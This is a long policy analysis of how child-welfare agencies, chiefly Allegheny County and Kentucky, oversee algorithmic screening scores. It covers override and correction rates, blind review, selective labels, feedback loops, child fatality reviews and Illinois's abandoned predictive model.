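A screener with training, time and authority may still bias her decisions to protect herself. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a person gathers evidence until there seems to be enough to act. The amount they require depends partly on the consequences they expect from a mistake.

Let p be the chance that a child is in danger, M the cost of missing that child and N the cost of a needless investigation. If an investigation would protect the child, it is the better choice when

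p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (N + M).

If missing a child in danger is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the screener should investigate whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5 percent. These figures are invented, but any agency that cares more about missed children than about needless visits will rightly have a low threshold. The screener may also fear an inquiry or losing her job if a child whose referral she closed is badly hurt. If that fear makes a miss feel 99 times as bad as a needless visit, she will investigate at 1 percent. Many more families will then be investigated, although their children are in no more danger than before.

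An agency can easily trace a missed child to a decision. Grimon and Mills calculate from California investigations in 2014–2019 that most children whom the agency confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that it did not investigate. Each of those reports has a date and the name of whoever closed it, but a needless investigation rarely leaves a similar record.

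A default to investigate adds to this pressure, but a low score can relieve it, because a screener who closes the referral can later say that she followed the tool. In Allegheny, before the county introduced defaults to close, staff investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, so caution seems to have mattered more than the protection a low score gave them.

Agencies can ease this pressure by judging each decision on what the screener knew at the time. They can also review both needless investigations and cases where screeners missed a child at risk, so that mistakes in either direction have some chance of being found.

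### What to measure

The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that staff reverse. Two other figures show whether they reverse the right ones. The correction rate is the share of wrong recommendations that staff correct, and the spoiling rate is the share of right recommendations that they replace with wrong decisions.

The table shows two invented offices. Each receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100 of them.

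| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 20 of 900 (2%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Wrong decisions if staff had followed the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions after staff review | 40 | 180 |

Office A's staff remove more than half of the errors. Office B's staff nearly double the number of errors, and would have done as well by overriding every tenth recommendation without reading it. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the two offices were equally good.

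The example also shows how demanding the job is when a tool is usually right. If a share w of recommendations is wrong, staff reduce the number of errors only when

w × correction rate > (1 − w) × spoiling rate.

If 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, overrides reduce errors only when staff are more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. If 30 percent are wrong, staff need to be only a little over twice as likely. When the model is more accurate, staff must either be better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones or override less often.

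An agency should calculate these rates separately for recommendations to investigate and recommendations to close, because an office could look good overall while correcting only one kind of error. Reversing a wrong recommendation to close may protect a child, while reversing a wrong recommendation to investigate spares a family an unnecessary investigation.

Raees and Papangelis explain why it also helps to record what staff thought before they saw the advice. A screener and the tool may reach the same answer by coincidence. Researchers therefore measure how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong, and how often they switched when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. An agency could calculate both if its software locked in a provisional recommendation before showing the score. Allegheny's software does something close to this by locking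 the screener's risk and safety ratings.

Comparisons between workers need care because workers may receive different types of call. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that Allegheny assigns calls by shift and that the types of call vary by hour and day. A night screener who overrides the tool twice as often as a day screener may do so only because the tool handles night calls worse.

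All of these measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong. Agencies rarely know this, partly because they seldom learn what happened to the children whose referrals they closed. They need a substitute for the right answer, and each way of getting one has weaknesses.

### Three ways to test the check

The simplest method is to log a reason for every override. The form should ask what the screener knew that the model did not, or which input looked wrong, and leave room for a sentence of explanation. From forty entries in three months like "father in jail, no contact with child", analysts would learn that the model gives weight to absent relatives. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct single outputs from those who watch the whole system and can redesign it, and the log lets the first group inform the second. Such a log might have exposed Allegheny's software fault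 sooner.

Staff may log the reason that sounds best instead of their real one, and they soon learn which phrases satisfy a supervisor. Also asking for a reason in a random tenth of the cases where they agree with the algorithm would make them less likely to agree just to avoid explaining themselves, and would show whether they had thought about those cases.

Blind second review lets the agency estimate the correction rate, which is the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that staff correct. A reviewer receives the call notes and the records as they stood on the day, without the score, the decision or what happened later, and says whether she would investigate. The sample must include cases in which staff followed the tool. For example, in an office with 1,000 recommendations and 100 overrides, reviewers might read 50 overrides and support 40 of them, which suggests that about 80 of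 the 100 were sound. They might also read 50 of the 900 recommendations that staff accepted and disagree with 5, which suggests about 90 mistakes among the 900. By these estimates, staff corrected about 80 of 170 wrong recommendations, or 47 percent. An agency that reviewed only the overrides would have found that four in five were sound, but would have missed the roughly 90 wrong recommendations that staff accepted.

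These estimates are rough. Another sample of 50 accepted recommendations might easily contain 3 mistakes or 8, which would imply 54 or 144 in the whole group. The reviewers can also be wrong. They may share the office's habits, and they read what the screener typed, so they cannot hear a frightened caller or notice a question that the screener never asked. Having two reviewers read some of the same files shows how much the answers depend on the reviewer. If they disagree about a third of the files, small differences between offices are not meaningful.

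Practice cases with planted errors come closest to a test with known answers. The agency takes old referrals, removes the names, and changes an input in some of them so that the score comes out too high or too low. Staff then decide these cases alongside others with correct scores. Because the trainers know which scores they altered, they can count how often staff reject a wrong one. The exercise puts no family at risk. *Sibyl* shows that screening teams can work with real past referrals outside their normal duties, and the training experiment also used low-stakes practice.

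Staff may act differently in an exercise than on a busy afternoon. They know that nobody will be hurt, and if one score in five is false, they will look harder than they would at a hotline where errors are rare. Planted errors also test only the faults that the trainers thought of. They can show whether a screener notices that a family's count of old reports has been changed from four to zero, but not whether she can tell when a correctly calculated score is a poor guide to a particular family. Because each person can do only a limited number of cases, the results are more informative about an office than about any one screener.

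Unlike logs and blind reviews of live decisions, practice cases can be run before an agency adopts a tool. If staff defer to false scores even in a quiet room with no calls waiting, the agency has good reason to doubt its oversight plan before the tool scores any family. Green wants the public to see the evidence at that stage.

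## What agencies learn from outcomes

Trainers already know the right answers when they test staff with planted errors. On a real referral, the answer may come months later, as a finding, a removal or a new call about the same child, or it may never come. If screeners and the people who maintain the model received these results, both could correct their mistakes. In Allegheny County, little of this information gets back to either group.

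### What screeners find out

Allegheny received 11,751 discretionary referrals in 2017, or about 500 for each of the 23 screener positions it had in 2019, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Before the county introduced the tool, screeners did not hear what happened to these families, whether the county investigated them or not. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that staff had "little opportunity for improvement." The tool alone did not change this. Screeners also work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so they rarely meet.

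The exception was a death or near-death, after which screening staff might learn that someone had wrongly closed an earlier referral. Such cases are very rare and reveal only one kind of mistake.

The simplest remedy is to send screeners the result of every investigation, but they could easily misread those results. A screener who thought a visit was justified only if the child was soon removed from home would conclude that she had been wrong nine times out of ten. But under the first version of the tool, the county accepted about 39 percent of investigated families for services, and some of the visits to those families probably helped.

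A yearly summary would keep a screener from reading too much into one case, but it would include few missed cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a case as missed when a child enters foster care soon after a referral is closed. Such cases make up roughly 2 percent of referrals, or about ten a year for a screener who handles 500. An equally good screener might have 5 or 15 by chance alone.

In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services was still planning to tell screeners when their overrides "may either improve or weaken performance." If the county measures performance by removals, which the model predicts, this feedback will train screeners to predict removals too. The county would then mark the screener who closed a truancy referral with a score of 19 as wrong if the 15-year-old entered care a year later after a quarrel at home. Over time, such feedback would make screeners'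 judgments more like the model's and less useful as a check on it.

An agency could instead ask investigators to write a few lines, for a random sample of visits, about what they found that the call had not revealed. A screener might learn that callers who mention a dirty house often leave out who is looking after the baby, and ask about it next time. This would take investigators' time, and the screener would learn nothing about the families she turned away.

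### The families nobody visits

An agency learns about harm in families whose referrals it closed only if someone reports them again. Suppose a county receives 100 referrals, investigates 40 and closes 60. Ten of the 100 children are being harmed, six in the investigated group and four in the closed group. Investigators find all six, but only one of the other four comes to the agency's attention, because a doctor reports the child. Staff then seem to have caught six of seven harmed children, or 86 percent, when they actually caught six of ten, or 60 percent.

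This is the problem of selective labels, and it makes overrides hard to judge. Suppose staff closed ten of the 60 referrals against the tool's advice, and two of the missed children were among them. If nobody reports those two again, all ten overrides look sound. Suppose staff also investigated ten families whom the tool would have passed over, and found harm in two. From these records, a manager would conclude that staff had correctly chosen safe families to close, even though two children in ten were in danger in both groups.

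Evaluators also miss harm that nobody reports. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to close a referral as accurate if nobody referred the child again within two months. Rittenhouse and colleagues use a stricter measure of harm, entry into foster care, but after staff close a referral, the child will rarely enter care unless someone reports a concern again. Both measures can still support a comparison of the years before and after the tool was introduced, as long as about the same share of harm went unreported in both periods, which seems likely but can't be checked.

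The gap also affects the next version of the model. Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 records for the 2018 version, each for one child in one referral. They had to leave out the 44 percent in which the county had not investigated, and fitted the model to the remaining 45,801.

Suppose 20 of the 100 referrals concern truancy, and staff investigate only the four in which the caller sounded most worried. Courts remove two of those four children. The model's data include truancy but not the caller's tone, so the developers would estimate a 50 percent chance of removal after a truancy referral. If staff had investigated all 20 and courts had removed one more child, the rate would have been 15 percent. The next version would score truancy referrals too high.

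The first version of Allegheny's tool included a model that predicted new reports and was fitted to closed referrals. The developers had good reasons to drop it. Adding its scores to the removal model's did not help identify children who were later injured, and racial differences are larger in the rate of first reports than at any later step. But after dropping it, the developers no longer fitted any part of the tool to families the county had turned away.

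Even complete records would not be enough to decide which families to investigate, because an investigation can change the outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) distinguishes tools that identify the riskiest cases from tools that identify the cases most likely to respond to help. If a visit leads to counseling and the child stays home, a model that predicts removal treats the case as low risk, even though the visit may have kept the child safe.

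*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes using staff decisions to fill some of the gaps in recorded outcomes, and tests the idea on hotline data. If nearly every screener would close a certain kind of referral, developers could treat that agreement as evidence about the risk. This works when the agreement reflects something staff know that the recorded outcomes leave out, but if staff are all missing the same thing, developers will build that error into the model.

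Hospital records are a better check because they also cover children whose referrals the county closed. Vaithianathan and colleagues matched referred children's records with visits to Pittsburgh's main children's hospital. After a referral that the 2018 version would have labeled high-risk, the odds of a visit were 73 percent higher for an injury and 46 percent higher for an abusive injury than after other referrals. As a test, the developers looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause. They found no strong link overall and concluded that the tool was identifying abuse-related injuries only. But among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 68 percent higher after a high-risk referral, a statistically significant difference. Some of the link with injuries may therefore reflect something other than maltreatment, such as which families use that hospital.

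### How an investigation raises the next score

Families the county does investigate have the opposite problem, because each contact adds to their records. Suppose the county investigates the hungry pupil's family in January and opens a case so that a social worker can help with food. In September a neighbor calls about shouting. The 2018 version of the model counts a child's referrals over the past 90, 365 and 548 days, as well as recent case openings, confirmed allegations and foster placements. The September score therefore draws on a longer record than the January score. It may reach 18, the cutoff for a default investigation, and a second investigation would add to the record again.

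Part of this effect does not depend on the investigation, because the teacher's call would count as an earlier referral even if staff had closed it. Only the case opening and any finding or placement result from the decision to investigate. The county has published the list of inputs but gives out their weights only on request, so the list alone does not show how much a case opening adds.

Some of these inputs lose their effect after 18 months, but others have no such limit, including whether the child has ever been the subject of a referral. In 2019 the county explained that the tool could no longer use a report once it was expunged, or legally deleted. Unfounded reports were expunged after a year and 120 days, while founded reports stayed for at least five years. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that a 2018 change in state law lets counties keep records in their own databases after the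 state has deleted them, so it is unclear how long an unfounded report can now affect a score.

Critics think the effect is serious. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that removal is a poor test of the tool's accuracy because the tool influences which children are removed. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) analyzed case notes from a Midwestern agency and concluded that the child welfare system itself put families at risk, partly because caseworkers watched parents too closely. That study concerns families already receiving services, but it suggests how an open case could produce further reports.

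The ACLU's objection applies to results from after August 2016, when the tool went live. It does not apply to the data behind the 2018 version, because the developers used referrals made by July 2014 and followed them only until July 2016. Those data reflect screeners' earlier habits but not the tool's influence. If developers fit a later version to newer referrals, that influence will affect the weights as well as the inputs.

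The county responded in 2019 that removal is reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge decides and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. That is a safeguard, but a family usually reaches the judge only after an investigator has visited. The county also argued that new referrals come from the community, but in the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues analyzed, agencies made 22 percent of discretionary referrals, including some by the county's own child protection workers. Families with an open case also meet more people who may report them.

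When the county considered showing scores to the managers who oversee investigations, it listed the risk of "reinforcing our own system behavior." Investigators do not see the scores, so a high score cannot directly influence the findings that feed into the next score.

It is hard to tell how strong the loop is. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of another system, which scores millions of children. Children with a relative who had been in contact with the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk. The auditors caution that some of this difference may reflect real danger that runs in families, so the figure does not measure the loop alone.

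Under the first version of Allegheny's screening tool, staff investigated 31 percent of referrals with low scores and 47 percent of those with high scores below the "mandatory" level. These rates suggest that if extra records moved a family from low to high, its chance of being investigated would rise by perhaps 16 percentage points. That is probably an overestimate, because high-scoring families also differ in what callers report about them. A score that triggers a default can have a larger effect, because staff follow roughly four in five defaults.

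Staff can weaken the loop by discounting a family's history, as Eiermann and colleagues found Douglas County caseworkers doing, and developers can weaken it by leaving out some inputs. The ACLU refitted Allegheny's model without inputs that mark a person permanently, such as whether a parent was ever in the county jail. Its measure of accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not, was about 74 percent and fell by less than one percentage point. The ACLU reasonably concludes that keeping such inputs is a policy choice. But its test kept the counts of recent referrals, which probably matter more to the loop.

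The study of families just above and below Allegheny's cutoff of 18 could measure the feedback loop more directly. If families who score 18 are reported and investigated more often in later years than families who score 17, the first investigation is probably part of the reason.

### When a score looks wrong

Allegheny's screeners can report scores they doubt, and child welfare managers review monthly reports on the tool's quality. The county's options then depend on the cause of a problem.

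If a record is wrong, correcting it should also correct the score, because the software recalculates scores as the data change. Some errors are harder to notice, such as when a person has two identity numbers in the Data Warehouse. The score may then leave out everything filed under one of them. The county uses matching software to find duplicates but acknowledges that the software misses some.

If the calculation is wrong, programmers have to fix it. That was slow in the first version, which had about 1,000 variables, each with its own script. A mistake in one script often affected others that were nearly the same, and programmers had to find and correct every copy.

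The incoming data can also change while the calculation stays the same. After behavioral health agencies changed how they classified diagnoses, some diagnoses became much more or less common than in the data the developers had used, so the old weights no longer suited them. In 2019 the county was still building software to alert analysts to such shifts.

Some problems come from how staff use the tool. In late 2017, short-staffed screeners began sorting calls into piles by how serious they sounded, before running the score. Some calls in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high scores when staff ran them, sometimes a week or two later. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the county wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all." The county now monitors how long each referral waits for a score and a decision.

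The county has also described refining the model with "ongoing feedback from call screening staff." The best example of staff changing the model is the addition of the current allegation. The developers had first left it out so that screeners could weigh it separately, but staff asked for it, and the county agreed because including it made staff more confident in the score.

The county does not explain who must respond to a report of a wrong score, or how soon, in either its 2019 answers to common questions or its public web page about the tool. Nor does it explain there who can correct a record that a screener finds is false, who can suspend a feature or the whole score while analysts look for a fault, or whether anyone goes back to the families affected. The last omission matters because the software fault produced wrong scores for more than two years.

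### Revising or withdrawing a model

The county has removed inputs before, but it did so by rebuilding the model more than two years after the launch. The 2018 version left out public benefits records and most behavioral health records because the new data no longer matched the old. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county updated that version as early as January 2019, when the available data changed again.

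Later revisions are harder to follow. Rittenhouse and colleagues date a third version to July 2019. The ACLU obtained the weights in use in July 2021 and treats them as a slightly altered second version. It describes the third version as a later one that again uses behavioral health diagnoses. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell which model scored a family in a given year, or whether that model's developers used referrals made after the tool was introduced.

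People could answer such questions from a public register if it listed each version of the algorithm, the years of data used to build it and the official responsible for it. New York City's yearly list is not detailed enough for this.

Agencies can withdraw a model, as Oregon did in 2022, but evidence of a problem does not always lead them to do so. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organizations abandon algorithms, includes Chile's Childhood Alert System. An independent audit found that the system used variables tied to poverty instead of safety and directed too much intervention at poor neighborhoods, but the ministry in charge rejected the results. The audit described in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* recommended changes such as clear rules for rare but serious warning signs. Its findings were not published until six years later, and the auditors argue that audits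 mean little if publishing them is optional.

The monitoring that the 2026 federal grants require would protect families better if each agency also decided in advance what error rate would make it stop using the model and who would have authority to switch it off.

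## Reviews after a child dies or is seriously harmed

An agency seldom learns what happened to families whose referrals it screened out, but it is usually told when a child dies. In many places, a team then reviews the file to find out whether anyone could have prevented the death, and these teams often review near-fatalities too. If a risk score contributed to closing an earlier referral, the review is one of the few times someone outside the hotline will look at that score.

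### How a review works

Kentucky is a useful example because staff of its legislature examine the state's review panel every year. According to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Kentucky Child Fatality And Near Fatality External Review Panel 2026 Update* (2026), a case qualifies for review if officials suspect abuse or neglect and the child has died, or a physician has certified that the child is in serious or critical condition. The panel could request the records immediately but prefers to wait until the child welfare department has finished its investigation, which takes 230 days on average and 395 days in Jefferson County, where Louisville is. Other states use different criteria; the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families, for example, reviews deaths and near-deaths only if the local agency had recent contact with the family.

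Melissa Currie, a pediatrician on the panel, told Public News Service (2025) that it sees only the "small portion" of cases that someone reported and the department accepted for investigation. The public health department adds a few deaths that never went through that process, nine in the latest year.

The panel has 17 voting members, including pediatricians, the state medical examiner, a prosecutor, a police officer and an addiction counselor. The head of the child welfare department attends without a vote. Before each monthly meeting, analysts write a summary and a timeline for every case in which they see at least one missed opportunity, and each member takes four or five cases.

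After the meeting, the Kentucky Child Fatality and Near Fatality External Review Panel (2026) posts a line for each case on a public website, with a code number in place of a name. Each line lists the type of harm, features of the family such as "financial issues", and a verdict such as "potentially preventable". The panel also publishes findings and recommendations every year. But the department controls much of what the public can learn about a particular child. According to The Louisville Focal's *Kentucky Conceals Details of 43 Child Deaths Under State Supervision* (2026), a lawsuit over public records showed that the department had withheld information on 43 children who died under its supervision.

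The panel cannot order agencies to act. Each agency that receives a recommendation has 90 days to explain how it will carry it out, or why it won't. Only 48 percent of the recommendations in the panel's 2022 report got an adequate answer by the deadline, and 36 percent did the next year. In 2026 agencies answered all 21 recommendations, most of them a few days late. They agreed to or had already carried out 16 and declined five, usually because they lacked money or legal authority.

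### Looking for a culprit or for a reason

In a traditional review, reviewers look for who broke which rule. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (2020) moved away from this partly because local agencies felt misunderstood when reviewers blamed errors on noncompliance. Its new reviews draw on safety science, the study of how accidents happen in complicated work, which developed in fields such as aviation and medicine. Reviewers talk to the staff who handled the case and map the pressures on them.

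The central idea is local rationality, which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes as "People do what makes sense to them at the time" (quoted in Carey's 2026 master's thesis, *Through the Family's Eyes*). A reviewer therefore tries to work out what the worker knew and was paying attention to before judging the decision.

To explain why the next screener is likely to make the same decision, a review has to ask why it made sense to the first one. Suppose a screener closes a referral about a baby whom a doctor later finds badly hurt, and she never read an old report about the mother's boyfriend. A reviewer looking for someone to blame may stop there, and the agency reprimands her and sends everyone a reminder. A reviewer who asks why she closed the referral learns that the boyfriend had two identity numbers and the old report was under the other one, that her screen displayed "low-risk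 protocol", and that six calls were waiting.

Collaborative Safety, a consultancy that sells such reviews, argues that agencies tend to respond to a death with new policies, training and compliance checks, which often make the work harder. The firm has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument applies well to a hotline, where every extra form takes time from the next call. The Maine Office of Child and Family Services hired the firm to review a group of child deaths, and staff at all levels, police and the state's child welfare ombudsman took part. The recommendations included setting deadlines that fit the workload and removing unnecessary tasks from the agency's investigations.

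The main objection to this approach concerns accountability, since some mistakes are negligent and a dead child's relatives may reasonably want to know who made them. But staff will speak frankly only if what they say cannot be used against them. A Kentucky law that took effect in July 2026 tries to resolve this conflict. It lets the review panel discuss a case in closed session with the workers who investigated it, once any court case has ended or prosecutors have declined to bring one. Nobody may use what the workers say as evidence in any hearing. The law also gives the panel supervisors' notes and reports from the department's own safety reviews. The panel will probably get better explanations as a result, but the public will hear them late and in summary.

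### Do reviews change practice?

Agencies that favor safety science can join the National Partnership for Child Safety. A University of Kentucky team advises members, and the National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention stores their data, according to the partnership's *Child Welfare Leaders from Across the Country Join Together*. Members also get training and help with high-profile reviews, as its *Partnership Activities Resource Guide* (2023) explains.

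Reviewers record their findings with the free Safe Systems Improvement Tool, which Cull, Lindsey and Epstein (2022) set out for members in *Safe Systems Improvement Tool*. In Oregon, a coordinator reads the case file, joins the review team and then talks to staff to learn the reasons for common casework problems, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safe Systems Analysis FAQ*. The Washington State Department of Children, Youth, and Families says reviewers should also look for the family's unmet needs and for bias in how caseworkers saw the family.

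A common tool lets members pool their reviews, and the National Partnership for Child Safety (2024) announced the first insights from the pooled data that December. These data are limited because every case in them ended badly. If 60 percent of reviews mentioned an overloaded worker, that would mean little without data on how often workers were overloaded in cases that ended well.

Evidence that reviews make children safer is limited. They rarely lead to systematic reform, according to the Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab's *Uncovering Opportunities to Keep Children Safe* (2024), which also warns that focusing narrowly on single cases can hide wider patterns.

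Kentucky's record is mixed. In 2024, the state's Child Fatality and Near Fatality External Review Panel objected that caseworkers were making home visits by phone or video, and the department wrote a policy stating that such contact does not replace in-person visits. The panel then saw slightly fewer such cases, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). But it has also spent five years urging agencies to prevent small children from swallowing drugs, and the number of these cases it reviewed rose by 104 percent over that time. The agencies may have been slow to act on good advice, or cannabis products may have spread too fast for any campaign to work.

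### What to ask when there was a score

A review team needs to know what staff saw when they made the decision. Allegheny's software recalculates scores as records change, so the score a reviewer looks up after a death may differ from the one the screener saw. The agency would have to save the displayed score, any default decision, the model version and the inputs. The team can then check the inputs against the records and read what the screener wrote before seeing the score. It should also ask what the caller said that the model could not use, how many calls were waiting and, if a supervisor overrode a default decision, why.

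The answers point in different directions depending on the score and the decision:

| | Staff investigated | Staff closed the referral |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | Screening worked. Look at the home visit, the services and the court. | Staff departed from the score. Ask what they knew that the model did not, and whether their reason was sound on the day. |
| **Low score** | Staff saw a danger that the model missed. Ask what they noticed, and why the investigation did not protect the child. | Both missed the danger. Check for wrong or missing records, then for warnings in the call. |

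When the score was low and staff closed the referral, there are three likely explanations, each with a different remedy. If an input was wrong, programmers can fix it and look for other families with the same error. If the agency had no earlier records on the family, no model that relies on records could have flagged them. If the caller described something alarming and the screener rated the danger as high before seeing the score, she or her supervisor may have deferred to the score (automation bias).

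A high score on a closed referral is easy to misuse because it looks like proof that staff should have obeyed the tool. Allegheny's staff override about 18 percent of defaults to investigate, but a review team sees only the overrides after which a child died or was seriously harmed. The team could compare the reasons staff gave in the case under review with their reasons for closing ten other high-scoring referrals in the same month. If the reasons are of similar quality, any problem lies in how the whole office handles high scores.

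In Allegheny, scores in the middle range carry no recommendation, so staff have nothing to follow or override. A review team would do better to list those cases separately than to include them in the table.

### Why one death after a low score proves little

Severe harm is so rare that even a good model will give low scores to some children who later die. Suppose a county receives 10,000 referrals a year, and its model sorts them like this:

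| Score | Referrals | Chance of death or near-death | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 6 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Low | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |

In this invented example, a child with a high score is 15 times as likely to die or nearly die as a child with a low score, which would make the model excellent. The county should still expect one death or near-death a year after a low score, because it has so many low-scoring families.

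If the scores had no predictive value, about five of the ten cases would fall in the low group, since it holds half the referrals. Finding only one there after reviewing all ten would be good evidence that the model works, but a journalist who heard only about that case would probably conclude that it doesn't.

If one case is expected in a year, chance alone would produce three or more in about one year out of 12, and four or more in about one year out of 50. Four cases would therefore be a good reason to search for a fault in the software. However rare the harm is, the agency also has to fix any error that a review finds in a particular file, such as the model never having received the family's earlier reports.

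### Illinois and the 100 percent alerts

Illinois dropped a predictive model in December 2017 after the deaths of children the model had not flagged. The nonprofit Eckerd Connects developed the model, Rapid Safety Feedback, in Hillsborough County, Florida, according to The Chronicle of Social Change. The tool gave each child who was the subject of an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or serious injury within two years.

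According to Gizmodo, the *Chicago Tribune* found that the software had given 4,100 children a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury and 369 children a 100 percent chance. Eckerd Connects repeated both numbers in its reply and did not dispute them.

Taken literally, the first figure means about 3,700 of those children would die or be seriously injured within two years. Kentucky, which has a little over a third of Illinois's population, reviews about 250 deaths and near-deaths a year. At that rate, all of Illinois would have about 1,400 in two years. "Serious injury" may cover more than Kentucky's near-deaths do, but the percentages were still hardly believable.

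Eckerd Connects said that a score measured how closely a case resembled past cases that ended in death or severe harm, not how likely that outcome was. It admitted that the wording on the state's screen was confusing, and noted that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analyzed. Picking out 3 percent of cases for a second look is sensible, but a worker who reads "100 percent" and then meets an ordinary family has good reason to doubt the next alert.

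The department's director, Beverly Walker, gave a different reason for ending the $366,000 program, saying it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017). She also said it had not predicted "any of the bad cases." Gizmodo named two of these cases, each the death of a child under two after multiple allegations.

Whether this verdict was fair depends on how many deaths Walker had in mind. Suppose a good model would place 30 percent of the children who later die among its top 3 percent. It would miss both of two such children about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) but all of ten only about 3 percent of the time, so missing two deaths is weak evidence against a model, while missing ten would be strong evidence.

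The case files gave better grounds for doubt. The *Tribune* found data-entry errors in two of the cases, and the program often failed to connect a child's investigations with those of siblings or other adults in the home, according to the Associated Press (2017). Eckerd Connects also blamed errors in the department's data. Illinois then began changing how it links investigations. It also considered asking for a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations, which would provide more data for any future model but also let an unfounded report count against a family for longer.

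### Kentucky's closed reports

*Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (Ladd, 2026) found from case files that Kentucky closes about half of the reports to its hotline without an investigation, and that dozens of children with earlier closed reports die or nearly die every year. In its latest report, a review panel examined 72 deaths and 176 near-deaths. The child protection department had prior history with 156 of the 248 families, and in 63 cases the panel thought that staff had "questionably screened out" an earlier referral.

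One of the children was an eight-year-old girl in Louisville who weighed 22 pounds when emergency workers found her in November 2023. A year earlier, staff had closed a report from someone worried that she had had infections and that nobody was bathing her properly (Ladd, 2026, *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl*). In its summary of what appears to be the same case, the panel calls the closed report a missed opportunity and also blames the medical system, because nobody followed up when she stopped coming to appointments. She had not seen a doctor for 18 months.

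These decisions do not seem to have involved a predictive risk model. Kentucky's screeners use Structured Decision Making, the questionnaires that Oregon's hotline adopted when it stopped using its model. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, which a legislative committee adopted in October 2026, lists common criticisms of the process, which are that the criteria are narrower than state law, staff do not link repeated reports, and the questions on neglect do not distinguish it from poverty.

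Supporters of predictive models can fairly cite the second criticism, since linking old reports is what the models do best. But a simple alert showing earlier reports would solve much of the problem, and a model that used only child protection records would not have shown that the Louisville girl had stopped seeing doctors. FREOPP, a think tank that favors the models, writes that Allegheny's tool "has been associated with" a 23 percent fall in deaths and near-deaths. This is weak evidence that a model would have saved children in Kentucky, because Allegheny has no comparison group and such events are so rare in one county that a few more or fewer would change the figure greatly.

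Kentucky received roughly 90,000 reports a year from 2019 to 2024, according to The Louisville Focal's *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026). If staff closed 45,000 of them, the 63 cases amount to about one for every 700 closed reports. The state would have had to double its investigations to reach them all by investigating every report, and caseworkers already averaged 30 cases in June 2026, above the legal limit of 25. The extra investigations would also have found less severe harm. The useful question is whether staff could have told the 63 apart from the rest at the time. As one way to try, the panel suggests looking again at reports that the department's own caseworkers made about families they knew and that the hotline closed.

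Workload may also explain some of the closures. As early as 2016, the panel wrote that screening out cases "may also serve to control workload." Yet the panel did not ask the department to check its screening decisions in any of its 21 latest recommendations. The closest recommendation was to count a parent's refusal of a newborn's vitamin K shot as possible medical neglect, and the department declined it. The department says its software now sends an urgent alert when new information about risk arrives on an open case.

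### Mistakes that rarely prompt a review

A needless investigation or removal can also do serious harm, but it does not trigger a review by Kentucky's panel. The panel therefore learns mainly about families whom the department should have watched more closely, and its advice tends to favor closer monitoring. For example, it wants the law to require doctors and midwives to report parents who refuse the vitamin K shot. That may save infants, but it will also lead to more families being reported to the hotline, and the panel will not see what happens to most of them.

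The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission (2024) studied how the department decides to remove children and whether judges kept families apart after parents had done what the state asked. At the time, 8,170 children were in care outside their homes. A general study like this can reveal a faulty procedure, but it does not examine an individual family's case to find where a mistake began.

To review cases in which it may have intervened unnecessarily, an agency would need a new trigger. It could send reviewers every case in which a judge refuses a removal or a child returns home within a few weeks, plus a random sample of investigations that found nothing. Reviewers could sort these cases by the algorithm's score. If the score was high, they would ask which records raised it and whether those records were correct and still relevant. If it was low, they would ask what the screener heard that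 made her investigate anyway.

Reviewers should also talk to the parents, who are most likely to know what the records got wrong. Carey, who investigated families for ten years and now works for Collaborative Safety, thinks child protection workers should apply local rationality to parents as well as to colleagues. Her example is a mother who misses her child's medical appointments because she would lose her job if she took time off. A caseworker who learns this can help her find other work or someone to take the child to the doctor, instead of sending her to a class.

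The sample can be small. If reviewers read 100 of Kentucky's roughly 45,000 investigations a year and judged 20 unnecessary, the statewide share would probably be between 12 and 28 percent. Reading 100 files a year would add about eight to the 20 or so that the panel now handles at each monthly meeting. Its members already complain about the time the work takes, so the legislature would have to pay for more analysts or create a second panel.

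## What families are told and what they can contest

Parents often know of errors in the records, but they can point them out only if they know an agency relied on those records. Suppose an investigator visits the hungry pupil's mother in Pittsburgh. The software recommended the visit partly because the Data Warehouse lists another woman's jail record under her name. To contest the score, she would have to know that staff used it, see the score and the reasons for it, get the jail record removed, and reach someone with authority to act on the mistake.

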